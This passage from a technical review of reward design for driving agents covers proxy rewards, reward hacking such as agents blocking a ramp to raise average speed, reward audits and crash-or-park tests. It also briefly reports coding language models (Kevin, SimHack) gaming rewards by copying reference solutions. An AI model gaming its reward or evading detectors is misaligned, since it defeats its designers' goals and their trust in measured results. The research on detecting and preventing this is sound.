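When the two ramp cars stop, they lose 30 m/s in total, while the motorway cars gain 100 m/s in total. The total speed would rise even if each motorway car gained only slightly more than 1.5 m/s. A stopped car can lower the total speed only by the speed it would otherwise have had, but its journey time grows without limit. After 90 seconds, the average journey is longer than it would be with merging.

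Blocking the ramp gives a higher average speed than merging only while the queue is short. With six cars in the queue, the average would drop to 19.2 m/s, below the 19.5 m/s for merging. So whether the exploit works also depends on how busy the ramp is and how long the simulation runs.

### Three of four traffic proxies failed

Pan and colleagues tested four proxies in traffic. Besides the merge, they used a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

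| Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

The acceleration proxy may be more harmful than it looks. Elsewhere in the study, one of the researchers labelled 7 of 10 merge policies as problematic, apparently for this proxy. But the labels rank policies against each other, so they don't show that larger networks did worse.

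The study also covered pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Overall, five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward. Greater capability sometimes helped. In the Atari game, the true reward was the game score, and one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points.

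### Larger networks, finer control and sudden shifts

The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. As the networks grew, the proxy reward tended to rise and the true reward tended to fall.

In their traffic experiments, Pan and colleagues also kept the network size fixed and varied how precisely the agent could control acceleration. They rounded each command to the nearest multiple of a set amount. If that amount is 1 m/s², for example, a command of 0.4 m/s² becomes 0. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly the same, so a designer who logged only the proxy would not have noticed the drop.

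For four of the nine proxies, including the three that failed in traffic, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size as the agent switched to a different behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. They warn that designers cannot rely on extrapolating from smaller networks, because the drop is hard to predict from the trend.

The merge example suggests a possible reason for the abruptness, though the study did not test it. If the ramp cars hesitate, enter at 5 m/s and force the motorway traffic down to 15 m/s, the average speed is 14.1 m/s, which is lower than if they merge properly or don't merge at all. An agent that merges well would have to pass through this lower-reward behaviour before it could get a higher reward by stopping, and a larger network may be better able to do so.

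### Detecting the shift without the true reward

In real traffic, a designer may rarely see the true reward, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted policy, one that people have checked and found acceptable. For the blocked merge, the trusted policy was a network with one layer of four units.

The detectors ran the unknown policy for five drives. Every ten steps, they compared the probabilities this policy gave to different actions with those the trusted policy would have given in the same situation. One detector averaged the differences over the drive, and another took the gap between the largest and smallest. The table shows how often each detector would rate a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

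| Flaw in the proxy | Policies tested | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed instead of commutes | 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |

The average difference worked best on three of the proxies but was barely better than guessing on the one that led to the blocked merge. With so few policies per row, small gaps between detectors are little evidence that one is better. The detectors also measure how much a policy differs from the trusted policy, so they may flag one that drives better. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective to discourage bad behaviour, but it would then have to work against an agent that is learning to evade it.

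### What carries over to shaping

A proxy reward replaces the true reward, while a shaping reward is added to it. In the blocked merge, the agent's reward did not include commute time, so the agent lost no reward by stranding its passengers.

Suppose the designer had instead kept average journey time as the true reward and added a bonus for average speed. In the example above, blocking the ramp for five minutes raises the average speed by 3.2 m/s and the average journey time by 19.1 seconds. Blocking therefore increases the total reward only if the bonus for each extra 1 m/s is worth more than 6 seconds of journey time. For a ten-minute block, the threshold is 14.6 seconds. Keeping the true reward does not rule out the exploit, but the exploit increases the total reward only if the bonus is much too large.

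The lane-change proxy is closer to shaping, because penalising lane changes too little has the same effect as keeping the true reward and adding a small bonus for every lane change. That proxy failed too, so adding a term to the reward can cause the same trouble as replacing the reward.

Stronger training can make the driving worse if the shaping reward has changed which policy is best, as it did for the car that circles the block. A potential-based reward avoids this problem.

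### A correlation that breaks under training

Average speed seems a reasonable reward because, in ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this kind of correlation to define reward hacking. They start from a reference policy, such as typical human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively (r > 0) with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises the proxy and gets a lower true reward than the reference policy does.

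This definition excludes rewards that were never related to the goal. It also sets a clear threshold for failure, although an agent that avoids failure can still drive far from optimally.

The correlation r gives almost no information about situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so such stops barely affect r. An agent that optimises average speed seeks out these situations, where the correlation no longer holds.

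Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward in the merge environment. They measured it on their own agents' driving, while Laidlaw and colleagues later measured it on human-like driving. In the other environments Pan and colleagues tested, the correlation was positive, but some agents still exploited the proxy.

### Staying close to a reference driver

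If the correlation holds only for familiar driving, a designer can penalise the agent for leaving familiar situations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(gain in true reward) ÷ σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward) ÷ σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. χ² measures how much the agent's behavior differs between the two policies. For each combination of situation and action, let p be the share of time the agent spends there under the trained policy and q the share under the reference policy, with later steps discounted. Then χ² is the sum of (p − q)² ÷ q over all combinations.

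Suppose human drivers spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the ramp, r is 0.5, and the agent otherwise drives as they do. If the agent doubles that share to 0.2%, the square-root term is about 0.03. If it raises the share to 10%, the term is 2.7, and the proxy reward would have to rise by 2.7 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

The formula doesn't apply if the agent enters situations that the reference policy never reaches, where q is zero. In some tasks it also cannot guarantee an improvement, even though a better policy exists.

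The agent trains with PPO on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². A second network learns to distinguish the agent's driving from the reference policy's, and its output is used to estimate p ÷ q. The agent loses more reward in situations where this ratio is high.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the same merge, with a reference policy that imitated the standard model of human driving. The table shows the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs.

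| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for choosing different actions | −1.29 |
| Proxy, with the χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

The χ² penalty prevented the blocked merge and closed 84% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. Penalising only differences in actions worked nearly as well here, but it did not improve on the reference policy in glucose control and pandemic policy. Small differences in action can add up, so a car that brakes slightly harder than a human at every step eventually stops.

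### What the remedy costs

The designer has to choose the strength of the penalty, and on the merge only a narrow range worked.

| Strength of the χ² penalty | Median true reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 |

Below this range the agent went back to exploiting the proxy, and above it the agent improved less on the reference policy. At a strength of 0.00002 the median looks good, but the standard deviation across runs was about 30, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best strength. Their theory suggests a value, but that value depends on r, which a designer also cannot calculate without the true reward.

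The method also requires a reasonable reference policy, new drives by that policy in every round of training, and a second network. The penalty applies to good driving as well as bad, so it would discourage a better way of merging that human drivers never use.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that the second network had trained too little. On the merge, the network's error stayed at about 1.4, roughly what guessing would give, and the agent still entered situations that the reference policy never reached. With much more training per round, the error fell to about 0.2 and the agent entered those situations less often.

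Liu and colleagues also changed the objective to train the agent against the worst true reward that would still have correlation r with the proxy. Their agents did better in these worst cases and remained competitive on the actual true reward. A designer can choose r by comparing worst-case results, without knowing the true reward, but the choice of r also determines which true rewards count as possible.

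In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) repair the proxy reward instead of restricting the agent. They learn a correction from preferences between the trained agent's drives and those of a reference policy, then add it to the proxy. The correction mainly lowers the reward for steps that the proxy overrates. It has the same form as a shaping reward, but the designer wants it to change which policy is best.

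In the traffic-merging task, the repaired reward produced agents that beat the reference policy, and longer training did not make them worse. In glucose control, however, longer training eventually worsened the results. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with human judges.

### When stronger agents exploit less

Some exploits disappear with more training. Roach's habit of waiting at green lights often went away later in training, probably because good driving earned more reward. But blocking the ramp earns more reward than even a skilful merge, so a more skilful agent still has an incentive to block it.

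Language models that write code show both patterns. Early work on *Kevin* (2025), a model that writes code for graphics processors, used a smaller model that often copied the reference solution. The smaller model rarely wrote correct code of its own, so copying was probably the only way it earned any reward. The developers switched to a more capable model, but it still sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the important ones unchanged, so they stopped rewarding such answers.

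*SimHack* (2026) examines 325 training runs on coding tasks. The onset of reward hacking depended on the model's initial tendency to cheat, the training method, and chance. Hacking began earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem, which is one of several ways to train the same model harder.

A later section describes a shaped driving reward under which training collapsed at large batch sizes. Some designers now look for loopholes in the reward before they begin reinforcement learning. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a benchmark that compares a planned path with up to three paths graded by human raters. The benchmark checks the plan only at three and five seconds, so the path could wander in between. It also uses only the best match, so a model could learn to aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy. The training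 reward instead checks the plan at every second from one to five and averages over the rated paths, with weights that the model cannot influence.

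## Testing a reward before it is trusted

A designer can find many faults in a reward before training starts. Any reward function ranks drives by their returns, so the designer can describe a few drives, add up the rewards for each, and check whether people would agree with the ranking. This takes far less time than training an agent, and it doesn't depend on an agent finding a loophole.

### Eight checks and an audit

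Knox and colleagues developed eight such checks and applied them to published driving rewards. They released the work in 2021 and published the journal version in 2023.

| Check | What the designer looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged |
| Mismatched preferences | Two drives that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other way |
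| Undesired risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would reject, but at which driving still earns more than staying parked |
| Learnable loopholes | Behaviour that raises the return while making the drive worse |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about and no term measures |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure much the same thing |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward that the designer adjusted after watching trained agents |
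| Incomplete description | A missing discount factor, time step or rule for ending a drive |

The last four are minor warning signs. As an example of a missing attribute, Abouelazm and colleagues describe a reward whose only safety term is a fixed collision penalty. Such a reward gives a near miss the same score as a safe drive.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and reconstructed the rewards of ten in full. For nine of those ten, they had to get missing details from the papers' authors. Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, including eight of the ten reconstructed in full. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reports that none of these eight separated its hints from its true reward or used a recognised method for keeping the best policy unchanged. Two acknowledged that they used shaping, and one acknowledged that it might do harm.

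The rewards the team could score on crashes come from papers published between 2017 and 2020, so the audit describes how researchers wrote rewards at that time.

### Crash or stay parked

Knox considers mismatched preferences, where a reward function ranks two drives differently than people do, the most powerful check he knows. In his illustration, one car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another never leaves its parking space. Most people would choose the parked car. But the moving car earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 when it crashes, for a total of 3, while the parked car earns 0, so the reward function ranks the crash higher.

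Nine of the audited rewards could be used to compare a drive that ends in a crash with a car that stays parked, and seven of them ranked the crash higher. In the original CARLA reward, driving half of a one-kilometre route earns 500 points, and the crash subtracts almost nothing. Another reward, from 2020, subtracts 50 for a collision but also 50 for running out of time. A parked car eventually runs out of time, so it loses as much as the car that crashes, and the terms for speed and distance determine which ranks higher. Only the intersection reward by Isele and colleagues and the reward for *LeTS-Drive*, a system for driving through crowds, ranked the parked car higher.

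A reward that fails this test doesn't necessarily produce a car that crashes on purpose, because arriving safely usually earns more than either drive. The fault matters when the car can't count on arriving safely and must choose between taking a risk and waiting.

### How many crashes a reward allows

Suppose a reward gives 1 per kilometre of progress and subtracts C for a crash. A car that crashes halfway along a 10-kilometre route has a return of 5 − C, and a car that stays parked has a return of 0, so the reward ranks crashing above staying parked when C is less than 5.

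But a reward with C = 6 passes the test and is still far too tolerant of crashes. To see this, suppose the car crashes on a share q of its trips, always halfway. Its average return is

10(1 − q) + q(5 − C)

This is zero, the same as staying parked, when q = 10/(5 + C). The car covers 10 − 5q kilometres on an average trip, so the distance it covers per crash is

(10 − 5q)/q = 10/q − 5 = C kilometres

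Knox and colleagues call this break-even point the indifference point. It does not depend on route length, because the reward adds 1 for each kilometre and subtracts C for each crash. Driving therefore earns more reward than parking whenever the car covers more than C kilometres per crash.

| Crash penalty C | Trips that end in a crash at break-even | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91% | 6 km |
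| 50 | 18% | 50 km |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 km |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 km |

With C = 50, a car that crashes on almost one trip in five does as well as one that stays parked.

Knox and colleagues converted the audited rewards to kilometres per collision in this way and compared the results with the records of American drivers. None of the nine rewards required driving as safe as that of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

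Isele and colleagues' intersection reward is one of the two that passed the crash-or-park test. With the returns worked out earlier (0.5 for crossing, −10.25 for crashing and −1 for waiting until the drive ends at twenty seconds), crossing and waiting have the same expected return when 14% of crossings end in a crash. If the drive ended after 100 seconds instead, waiting would earn −5 under the same formula, and the break-even crash rate would rise to about half.

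Safety has no standard definition that designers could use to work out the right penalty, but the indifference point at least converts an arbitrary penalty into a crash rate that people can discuss.

### The same tests on two rewards from 2026

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for how well driving agents generalise, uses a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a collision penalty of α + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second and α is drawn at random between 0 and 3 during training. Progress towards a goal is not rewarded, so a car that crashes on the way to its first goal has received almost no reward and ranks below a parked car.

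The risk calculation is less reassuring. At 10 metres per second, the crash penalty is between 1 and 4. On single-goal drives, the agent breaks even if it crashes on half of them at the lowest penalty, or a fifth at the highest.

The agents that Sisask and colleagues trained for the streets of Tartu earn 0.25 per waypoint and lose up to 1 + 0.1v for hitting another vehicle, where v is speed in metres per second. If the speed limit is 50 km/h, the largest penalty at the limit is about 2.4, which cancels the reward for roughly ten waypoints. Waypoints are about five seconds apart, so an agent driving at that speed could crash once every 0.7 kilometres and still earn about as much from waypoints as it loses from crashes.

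The researchers' training drives last at most 40 seconds. At the maximum weight on the crash penalty, a car that crashes halfway through a 40-second drive has earned 1 and loses 2.4, so the reward passes the crash-or-park test. But the researchers draw each car's weight uniformly between 0 and 1, and for about 40% of the cars the reward ranks crashing above parking.

These calculations show how unsafe a car can be under each reward and still earn more by driving than by not driving. They leave out discounting and the smaller reward terms. They also don't predict how often the trained agents crash, since a car that never crashes still earns the most under both rewards.

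### Clipping and discounting can cancel a penalty

Training code can greatly shrink a large penalty before it reaches the agent. Knox gives the example of a reward that subtracts 1,000,000 for a collision and adds 1 for arriving. If the code clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a collision subtracts only 1. An agent that crashes on half its drives and arrives on the rest then has an average reward of zero.

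Discounting has a similar effect on distant crashes. On the 10-kilometre route, a car travelling at 10 metres per second crashes after 500 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, discounting divides the crash penalty by more than 10²¹ at the start of the route. No practical value of C would therefore make the parked car rank higher than the car that crashes. The penalty influences the agent only in about the last minute before the crash.

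Knox therefore recommends keeping two discount factors. The first is part of the task and determines how designers score a finished drive. He would set it to 1 for drives that end. The second is a training setting and can be lower. Designers can run the checks with the first to see whether the reward ranks drives sensibly, and with the second to see what the agent is learning from.

### The car that never sets off

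A very large crash penalty can keep an agent from learning to drive. An untrained car crashes almost as soon as it moves, so if each crash subtracts 100,000 from the reward and each kilometre adds 1, the agent quickly learns to stand still and never gets the practice it needs. Agents with only a collision penalty tend to stay put, as the baseline in *DriveMind* did. A large penalty also makes the returns noisy, because one rare crash outweighs thousands of kilometres of progress.

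Knox proposes keeping the large penalty in the true reward, so that it ranks outcomes as people do, and putting any guidance in a separate shaping reward. He also cites the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, which recommends putting knowledge about good behaviour into the agent's initial policy or value estimates. For instance, a driving agent that starts by imitating people should crash less from the outset.

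By this reasoning, a car that would crash more often than people accept should stay parked on a real road. In a simulator a crash harms nobody, so the car's refusal to move is a training problem. Lowering the crash penalty in the true reward would get the car moving, but the reward would then misstate the task. A designer could still train with a low penalty and raise it later, though this has the same drawbacks as fading out a shaping term.

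### Tuning a reward by watching one agent

Most designers write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward until the agent behaves as they want, rather than testing the reward before they trust it. All eight driving papers whose authors described their process to Knox and colleagues used this trial and error, as did 92% of 24 reinforcement learning experts in a separate survey.

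The designer tests the reward with only one algorithm and one choice of settings, so it may not work as well with others. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) investigated this problem in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, not a driving task. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

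A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with a simple algorithm that learns a table of values, and ranked them by how well the agents did on the true measure during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the reward functions again.

| Change | Correlation between the two rankings |
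|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C (107 rewards) | 0.25 |
| PPO to DDQN (107 rewards) | −0.04 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. A2C and DDQN are two other common algorithms for training neural networks. One reward led to about 232,000 successful steps over all of training with DDQN but only 107 with A2C. The gap narrowed but remained large when the researchers repeated the test with more agents.

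The score covers the whole of training, so a low score can mean that the agent learned slowly, not that it ended up with the wrong behaviour. A designer who judges a reward by watching an agent train will find it hard to tell the two apart. Of the 107 rewards, the true measure itself scored best under both PPO and A2C.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct for at least the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted it, meaning that a reward they had discarded did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN for one that scored about 1,000.

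More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task when the food and water were in opposite corners. Most had rated each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the ratings would add up. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on every step, even though the ratings look sensible. The lane reward made circling the block worthwhile in the same way.

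Nearly all the participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn the task from the sparse reward.

Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms less reliable. Suppose researchers tune a driving reward with one version of their algorithm, then remove a component and find that the car drives worse. The component may be useful, or the reward may just suit the version they tuned it with. The CLIP bonus in CLIP-RLDrive helped a DQN agent but hurt a PPO agent, so a designer who had tried only one of them would have misjudged the bonus.

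### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

The crash-or-park test compares one pair of drives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the idea to a whole set. A person ranks the drives, the designer ranks them by return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

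P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The designer can calculate it without a trained agent or a known true reward.

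Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a toy driving example. Arriving has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. They add a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing, which has an average return of 4.

| Rank | Person | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrive | Arrive |
| 2 | Stay parked | Gamble |
| 3 | Gamble | Stay parked |
| 4 | Crash | Crash |

The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The gamble is essential because without it the rankings would match perfectly, even though this reward's break-even point is a crash on every sixth drive.

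The coefficient gives every pair the same weight. Knox's reward from the start of this section gives 3 for crashing and 0 for parking, so it ranks crashing above parking. If arriving earns 8, it also ranks the gamble above parking. Two of the six pairs are then wrong, but the coefficient is still positive, at 0.33. A designer therefore has to check which pairs disagree as well as the coefficient.

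Adding a potential-based reward doesn't change the coefficient if the drives in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states, because it then adds the same average amount to both returns. If the starting states differ, the added reward can reverse the order of a pair without changing the best policy.

The result also depends on which drives the person ranks. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set, such as one produced by agents partly trained on different rewards. In the Hungry Thirsty gridworld, the coefficients from 12 recorded runs correlated highly with those from 1,200. City driving has many more kinds of situations, so 12 drives could easily miss one in which the reward is wrong.

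### Studies with practitioners

The 2025 study tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. Eleven practitioners saw pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and a ranking of 12 runs. The ranking was supposed to come from an expert, but the researchers generated it from the task's true measure. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% with an added plot of the rankings. They also reported a lower mental workload. The researchers did not count the time a real expert would need to rank the runs.

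In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a harder task. Another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. All of them saw 15 pairs of clips, with an expert's preference and the current reward's returns for each pair. Six also saw the coefficient, which was updated whenever they changed a weight.

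Agents trained on rewards from these six participants landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is statistically significant, but the groups are tiny. The second group's figures would be the same if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average. Agents trained on the simulation's default reward landed on the pad 100% of the time.

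Neither study of practitioners involved driving. The 2026 work does include a driving test, in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, but there a program set the weights. The coefficient changes in jumps as pairs switch order, so a program can't improve it by small steps. Muslimani and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC, which averages

y × tanh(α × (return of drive 1 − return of drive 2))

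over all the pairs. Here y is 1 if drive 1 is the preferred one and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the score responds to differences in return.

To produce a fast driver, researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of drives by lap time and used the labels to learn the reward's weight on progress, keeping the rest of the reward fixed.

| Reward | Weight for progress | Average lap | Cars that failed to finish a lap, out of 552 |
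|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Learned with the standard method | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

They also learned rewards for aggressive and timid racing from 118 pairs, which they labelled using measures such as collisions and attempts to overtake. No human judge ranked the drives in either racing experiment. The aggressive reward had almost no collision penalty. Agents trained on it collided and left the track more often than those trained on the default reward, but did not finish in significantly better positions. The method reproduced the style in the labels, whether or not it was good driving.

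Soft-TAC did better on lap times because its tanh curve is almost flat when the difference in return is large, so pairs that the reward ranks badly wrong barely affect the weights. That helps when the label is a mistake or depends on something the reward can't measure. But if the reward ranks a crash far above a parked car, Soft-TAC could leave that error uncorrected for the same reason. A designer who learns a driving reward with this method should still run the crash-or-park test on it.

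## Simpler rewards and adjustable weights

The checks in the previous section test an existing reward for faults. Some designers instead start with fewer terms, so that less can go wrong, or wait until after training to choose the weights.

### Progress multiplied by penalties

*CaRL* trains an agent in CARLA with only one source of reward, the progress the car makes along its route:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

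RC is the progress made on this step, as a percentage of the whole route. Each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1 that stays at 1 while the car obeys the corresponding rule. The speeding factor falls steadily from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. Another factor falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane marking, except at junctions. Driving in the oncoming lane or on the sidewalk sets a factor to 0. Coming within a second of a collision halves the reward for the next 50 seconds.

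Serious infractions end the drive: collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 if the drive ends with a collision or with running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

The table shows how the reward is calculated for one step on a one-kilometre route with a 30 km/h speed limit, at ten steps per second.

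| What the car does | RC | Penalty factors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at 30 km/h | 0.083 | 1 | 0.083 |
| Drives at 34 km/h | 0.094 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| Drives at 38 km/h | 0.106 | 0 | 0 |
| Stands still in the lane centre | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hits another car at 30 km/h | 0.083 | 1 | −0.917 |

At 34 km/h the car travels farther but earns about half as much reward, and it can't drive the same metres again to earn the full amount.

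The lane-centre factor is a hint, like the lane terms in older rewards. But because it multiplies progress, it can only reduce the reward the car gets for moving. The car also loses little when it has a good reason to ignore the hint. If a parked lorry forces it into the oncoming lane for 20 metres, the car loses 2 of the route's 100 points and carries on.

The reward does badly on the crash-or-park test, because a car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car gets 0. By the indifference calculation, driving beats parking as long as the car covers more than ten metres per crash. The designers kept the crash penalty T small so that an untrained car would not learn to stay put. They also wanted the reward to have the same best policy as the driving score, which likewise gives some credit for an unfinished route. The main deterrent to crashing is again that it ends the drive.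 At 30 km/h and a discount factor of 0.99, the lost progress is worth about 8 points, compared with 1 for T.

### Larger batches reversed the ranking

PPO alternates between recording a stretch of driving and learning from it. To learn, it divides the recorded steps into mini-batches and adjusts the network once for each. Larger mini-batches make it practical to collect data from many simulators at once.

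*CaRL* compares agents trained on its own reward with agents trained on Roach's sum of speed, position, heading and steering terms, using two mini-batch sizes. It tests them on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes, each one to two kilometres long with at least five dangerous situations. The table shows the mean driving score and standard deviation over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 steps | Mini-batches of 1,024 steps |
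|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| *CaRL* | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batches, the Roach agents stayed still on many routes. The designers suggest that averaging over more steps smooths out the random variation in the updates, and that this variation helps an agent leave a local optimum.

Roach's formula shows why standing still could be such an optimum. On a clear road, a car parked in the lane centre earns 0 per step. An agent early in training that drives at 3 metres per second, a metre off centre and pointing 17 degrees away from the lane, earns 0.5 for speed but loses 0.5 for position and 0.3 for heading, a total of −0.3. It would have to steer much better to earn more by driving than by parking. Under *CaRL*'s reward, the same driving earns slightly more than parking.

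The comparison leaves several explanations open. Runs at both mini-batch sizes seem to have used 10 million simulator steps, so those with larger mini-batches would have had a quarter as many updates. The Roach agents had begun to accelerate but not to steer by the end of training, so they may have needed longer. But the simple reward did better with equally few updates, so the shortage of updates can't fully explain the Roach agents' results.

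The two rewards also differ in several ways. Unlike Roach's reward, which adds its terms, the *CaRL* reward multiplies them, has a limited total, and uses no hand-written rules for the desired speed. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered, and it covers only one shaped reward and one algorithm.

A second experiment by the same designers suggests that adding reward terms together is not harmful in itself. On nuPlan, a simulator that replays 15-second scenes from real traffic, they trained one agent on a weighted sum of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort. With mini-batches of 8,192 steps, this agent scored higher than the one trained on the multiplied reward, although it also had twice as much training data. In nuPlan the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, so it can't begin by standing still. When the designers tried the summed reward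 in CARLA, where cars start from rest, performance got worse. Both results fit the idea that the harm comes from rewarding the car for not driving.

### Scaling up to 300 million steps

Training with the simple reward worked even with large mini-batches, so the designers could train on far more data. They first widened the agent's view from 30 to 78 metres ahead and made some smaller changes. With these changes, the driving score was 31 after 10 million steps. With 300 million steps and mini-batches of 16,384, the score rose to 64. That run took a week on eight graphics processors.

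Roach with its original settings scored 22 on the same routes, but the reward accounts for only part of the 42-point gap. Better PPO settings and a small change in how the trained agent picks its actions raised Roach's score to 34, and nobody trained an agent on Roach's reward for 300 million steps. In the direct comparison at 10 million steps, the agent trained on the simple reward scored 38 against Roach's 34, a difference within the variation between runs.

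In the same comparison, the imitation-learning planner PlanT scored 62 and the rule-based planner PDM-Lite scored 73. PDM-Lite has the advantage of knowing which dangerous situation is coming. *CaRL*'s agent drove 31% faster but often missed motorway exits.

### Weights that the policy can see

*CaRL* avoids most of the usual weights. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) keeps them but trains with many different sets. In its simulator, Gigaflow, copies of one policy control all the road users, up to 150 at a time. Each car is given its own random reward weights at the start of each drive. The policy receives these weights as inputs, alongside the car's speed and surroundings, and PPO trains it on the reward they define.

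The same network therefore learns to take risks when a car's collision weight is low and to drive carefully when it is high. Cars can't observe each other's weights, so each must handle both kinds of driver. After training, the designer can change how a car drives by changing its input weights, without retraining.

The table shows some of the terms. Reaching a goal or an intermediate waypoint earns 1.

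| Term | Weight during training | Setting for careful driving |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, plus 0.1 per metre per second | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Hard acceleration, braking or cornering | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Direction relative to the lane, per second | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Distance from the lane centre, per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.00375 |
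| Moving forward at over 2.5 m/s, per second | 0.0025, fixed | 0.0025 |

With the careful settings, the cars averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. Every car in that test ran the same policy, so the figure doesn't apply to driving among people.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the policy with 200 random weight settings on scenes from nuPlan and grouped the resulting paths to find out which weights change the driving most. The preferred position within the lane had the largest effect, followed by how close the car had to get to its goal. With a high lane-centre weight, the car stayed in its lane even when changing lanes would have helped it make progress. The lane-centre reward can therefore still override progress, but a designer who notices this can lower the weight in seconds.

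*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses the same technique to produce aggressive, normal and cautious traffic with a single network. The agents trained for Tartu also received random weights as inputs, but they sometimes drove around red lights even at the maximum penalty.

### How minimal Gigaflow's reward is

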